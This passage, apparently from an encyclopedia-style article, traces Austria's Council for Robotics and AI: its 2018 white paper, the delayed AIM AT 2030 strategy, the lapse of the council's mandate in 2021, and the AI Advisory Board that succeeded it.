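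| Head of the mandate | Field of action in the white paper | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | Technology, research and the economy | Choose priority applications quickly |
| Legal conditions | Society and law | Develop tools to certify and audit AI systems |
| Prevention of harm | Divided between society and law, and work and qualifications | Ensure that automated decisions do not discriminate |
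| Public information | Awareness, communication and public relations | Let school classes visit research laboratories |
| None | Work and qualifications | Retrain employees |

The council divided the prevention of harm among chapters, which let it discuss each danger where it would arise, such as in a hiring decision or on a factory floor. The drawback is that no chapter explains how the government should recognise new dangers in time, although the mandate required this. The council came closest by recommending continuous monitoring of research and technology.

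In the chapter on technology, the council advised Austria to look for niches in international research rather than measure itself against China, the United States, Japan or Germany. It wanted sensitive applications to be tested in protected environments where researchers, companies and politicians could learn quickly. It also called for a debate about opening public data, such as health data, to researchers while protecting citizens' interests.

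The council was cautious about job forecasts. It noted that experts strongly disputed the prediction by Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and others that automation would affect almost half of all jobs. Such models did not distinguish between occupations and the individual tasks within them, so they probably overestimated what machines could take over. The council gave more weight to the estimates of the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna, which put 9% of Austrian jobs at risk, and the OECD, which put 14% of all jobs at risk. The OECD also thought about 32% of jobs were likely to change considerably. The council considered retraining the most urgent task and wanted more women in technical occupations.

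The council saw little need to change the basic principles of the law on damages. At the time, a court had to trace unlawful conduct to a person, such as a robot's owner, user or manufacturer, because a machine's error did not count as unlawful conduct. The council suggested stricter maintenance duties and greater use of liability without fault. In criminal law, it saw a danger that nobody would be responsible in some cases, and thought that holding organisations liable could close this gap. It did not consider legal personality for robots a priority.

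#### AI as the council saw it in 2018

The council's account of AI describes the technology of 2018. It wrote that learning systems could outperform people at some narrowly defined tasks, but that human-like general intelligence was not yet achievable with known methods. Its examples included AlphaZero, a Google program that in December 2017 had taught itself to play chess at world-champion level within hours. It also noted that a sticker on a stop sign could prevent a neural network from recognising the sign. The council wrote this four years before ChatGPT appeared, and its picture of separate systems for separate tasks is now out of date. It also judged that tasks requiring physical dexterity would usually be harder to automate than those software can do alone, and that view has held up better.

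#### Public participation and a repeated process

The council thought that many people knew too little about robots and AI to tell fact from science fiction, and that the media offered little factual information. It suggested research laboratory visits for kindergartens and schools, and an interactive website run by the council. Its model for involving citizens in the strategy was the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, a set of principles that the University of Montreal had developed with the help of public workshops.

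Citizens were also to discuss larger questions, such as how AI might affect democracy and how society should divide paid and unpaid work between people and machines. The council had not held such a debate when it wrote the white paper, and it said the paper would need to be adapted to the results of a broad future public discussion.

The council also advised against a single, all-embracing strategy. It argued that the subject was too complex and changed too quickly for anyone to plan far ahead with complete information. It therefore recommended that the government work in small steps, keep watching the technology and build in regular reviews. The government could start with measures that promised quick results and with urgent protection against harm, while beginning slower reforms of schools and social security. The council called this approach "strategizing" and described its own white paper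 as provisional.

### How the government used the white paper

Hofer (2018) told parliament on 22 November 2018 that the white paper had been presented that morning. He spoke for nine minutes in a debate about Austrian research, and only part of his speech was about the council. He expected fully autonomous driving to be possible in Austria in the early 2030s and asked what this would mean for driving schools and traffic lights. He urged particular caution with care robots because, he said, a machine could never replace human empathy. He said the council was trying to answer such questions, but he did not discuss any of its recommendations.

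The following day, Hofer and Schramböck signed the cabinet paper that based AIM AT 2030, the planned national AI strategy, partly on the white paper. The cabinet approved the plan the next week. The two ministries must have been preparing it before the white paper came out, so the council probably influenced what the process covered more than the decision to start it.

As a first step, BMVIT and BMDW were to produce a short mission statement drawing on the council's expertise. The working groups would start in January 2019, deliver an interim report in May and finish the strategy by the third quarter. The ministries shared many of the council's aims, including support for small firms and a public debate about AI. They also wanted to introduce AI into policing, which the council had not proposed. The council's closest example to policing was software used in the United States to predict whether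 offenders would reoffend, and it cited this as a case where automated predictions could be ethically questionable.

A national newspaper at the time called the council's statements general but important. They were general in that the council called for "significant" state investment without naming a sum, and its recommendations set no dates and named no responsible ministries. Germany, by contrast, had just announced about three billion euros in additional AI funding up to 2025 and 100 new professorships. But the council had meant the white paper to start the strategy process, and it left the details to others.

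In September 2019, the statutory research council, another advisory body, referred to the white paper in a recommendation supporting a programme for the safe and responsible use of AI. The recommendation, now on the website of the research council's successor, FORWIT (2019), proposed 4.0 million euros for pilot projects and a brand called "Trustworthy AI – Made in Austria". The reference does not show that the programme depended on the white paper.

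### Why did the strategy take until 2021?

The government did not keep to its timetable. The coalition collapsed in May 2019, the month the interim report was due, and Hofer left office. An interim cabinet of experts governed from June until January 2020, when the People's Party and the Greens formed a coalition. In November 2019, the ministry official Wiesmüller reported that 150 experts from research, business and public administration had taken part in the working groups. The process had also included conferences, a meeting of interested organisations and online consultations. It produced an expert paper that the government still had to turn into a strategy.

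Schramböck and Gewessler, a minister from the Greens, presented the strategy at Alpbach in August 2021. In the broadcast discussion that October, which the Austrian Parliament transcribed, Köszegi blamed the delay on two changes of government and the interim cabinet. Maria Theresia Niss, a member of parliament for the People's Party, agreed and also blamed the pandemic, which had arrived just as the new coalition wanted to move forward. She called the strategy "agile" and said the government would fill in the details. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens accepted the criticism that Austria had missed opportunities, but said that its support for AI predated the strategy and would continue beyond it.

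The changes of government explain why Austria missed the 2019 deadline, but they explain less of the delay after January 2020. The new coalition had the expert paper from the start and still needed about nineteen months. The pandemic plausibly caused part of that delay, though other European countries faced it too. Petra Oberrauner, a Social Democratic member of parliament, said in the same broadcast that other EU countries had started in 2018 and were already evaluating their strategies.

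The strategy had three main goals: responsible use of AI for the common good, a strong position for Austria in AI research and innovation, and a competitive economy. Several research institutions called the strategy a "bitter disappointment" in a joint statement. Clemens Wasner of the association AI Austria described it as a declaration of intent at the level other governments had reached in 2018, and pointed out that neighbouring countries had already set aside hundreds of millions of euros. Gerhard Deimek of the Freedom Party said that the government had spoken of an average of 200 million euros a year when presenting the strategy, but that the money was not in the budget.

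In November 2021, the government set up the AI Policy Forum, a working group of several ministries, to decide which of the strategy's 91 measures were most urgent and which already had funding. According to the list that Gewessler (2023) gave parliament, a survey of the ministries in the second quarter of 2022 found 20 measures with at least one completed activity. She warned that this did not mean the measures were complete. The forum was also collecting information for a possible update of the strategy. This resembles the regular review that the council had recommended in 2018, but there is no evidence that the ministries took the idea from the white paper.

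The government also commissioned an information website for 99,680 euros, including events and a newsletter. The council had suggested a website for the general public, but this one was for people already working with AI in research, business and public administration. The council no longer existed when the ministry asked companies for quotations in September 2022.

### When did the council end?

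The council lasted beyond 2019, the end date that some accounts give. They may give that date because the strategy's working groups finished that year and no later publication by the council is known. In November 2020, the telecoms regulator RTR described Köszegi as the council's chair when it announced her public talk, *Künstliche Intelligenz & Robotik* (2020). The parliamentary broadcast of 18 October 2021 still introduced her as chair, and the membership that Coeckelbergh lists also runs until 2021.

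In an answer to parliament on 9 March 2022, Gewessler (2022) wrote that the council's mandate had expired in October 2021 and that the ministry had not extended it. She did not give the day, but if the mandate ran for exactly four years from the first meeting, it ended on 24 October, six days after the broadcast. A four-year mandate would also match the term reported for Martina Mara.

The council formally existed for four years, but its activity in the last two is hard to trace. Its mandate required regular recommendations to the minister, yet only the white paper is public. The council may have given other advice privately, for instance in its coordination talks with the ministry about the strategy. Köszegi's public appearances show that she was still in office, but not how often the council met.

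Gewessler said the mandate was not extended because a reorganisation of Austria's advisory councils was planned. She was answering questions about the government's plans to reorganise the research councils and merge its advisory boards on robots and AI. Four government departments were then in the final stage of negotiating a bill. The reorganisation led to FORWIT, which Doppler noted was formed by merging the research council and the science council. FORWIT advises on research and innovation in general, and the robotics council had no direct successor for more than two years after its mandate expired.

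### The AI Advisory Board

The AI Advisory Board (*Beirat für Künstliche Intelligenz*) started work in early 2024. Unlike the robotics council, it has a legal basis in the act that governs KommAustria, Austria's communications authority. The act requires members to have excellent knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology. When Doppler questioned the finance minister about the board on 15 February 2024, its members had already met, although the board had not yet formally constituted itself. She objected that they had begun before the legislation was complete and called the board an expensive election gimmick. Doppler belonged to the opposition, but her complaint about the timing was based on what a committee of the upper house had heard two days earlier.

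The board's chairman, Horst Bischof, worked closely with FORWIT. On 7 October 2024, FORWIT and the board called on the next government to revise AIM AT 2030 completely. Their seven joint recommendations, announced in FORWIT's *AI*, also include a concrete implementation plan for the strategy, a state secretariat for digitalisation and an independent national centre for AI. Bischof wanted the government to treat the opportunities and risks of AI equally, partly because public trust depended on it.

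In FORWIT's *AI Factory Austria*, probably from spring 2025, Bischof welcomed a new centre that would give companies and researchers access to computing power and training. He said it included key elements of the national centre that the two bodies had requested, but he and FORWIT's chairman still saw an urgent need for an updated AI agenda. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der österreichischen Verwaltung*, from November 2025, the Federal Chancellery official Clemens Denner (2025) still listed AIM AT 2030 as Austria's AI strategy, together with an implementation plan. The AI Factory statement is the latest clear sign of the board's work, and it is uncertain whether the board still has the same task and members at the end of 2026.
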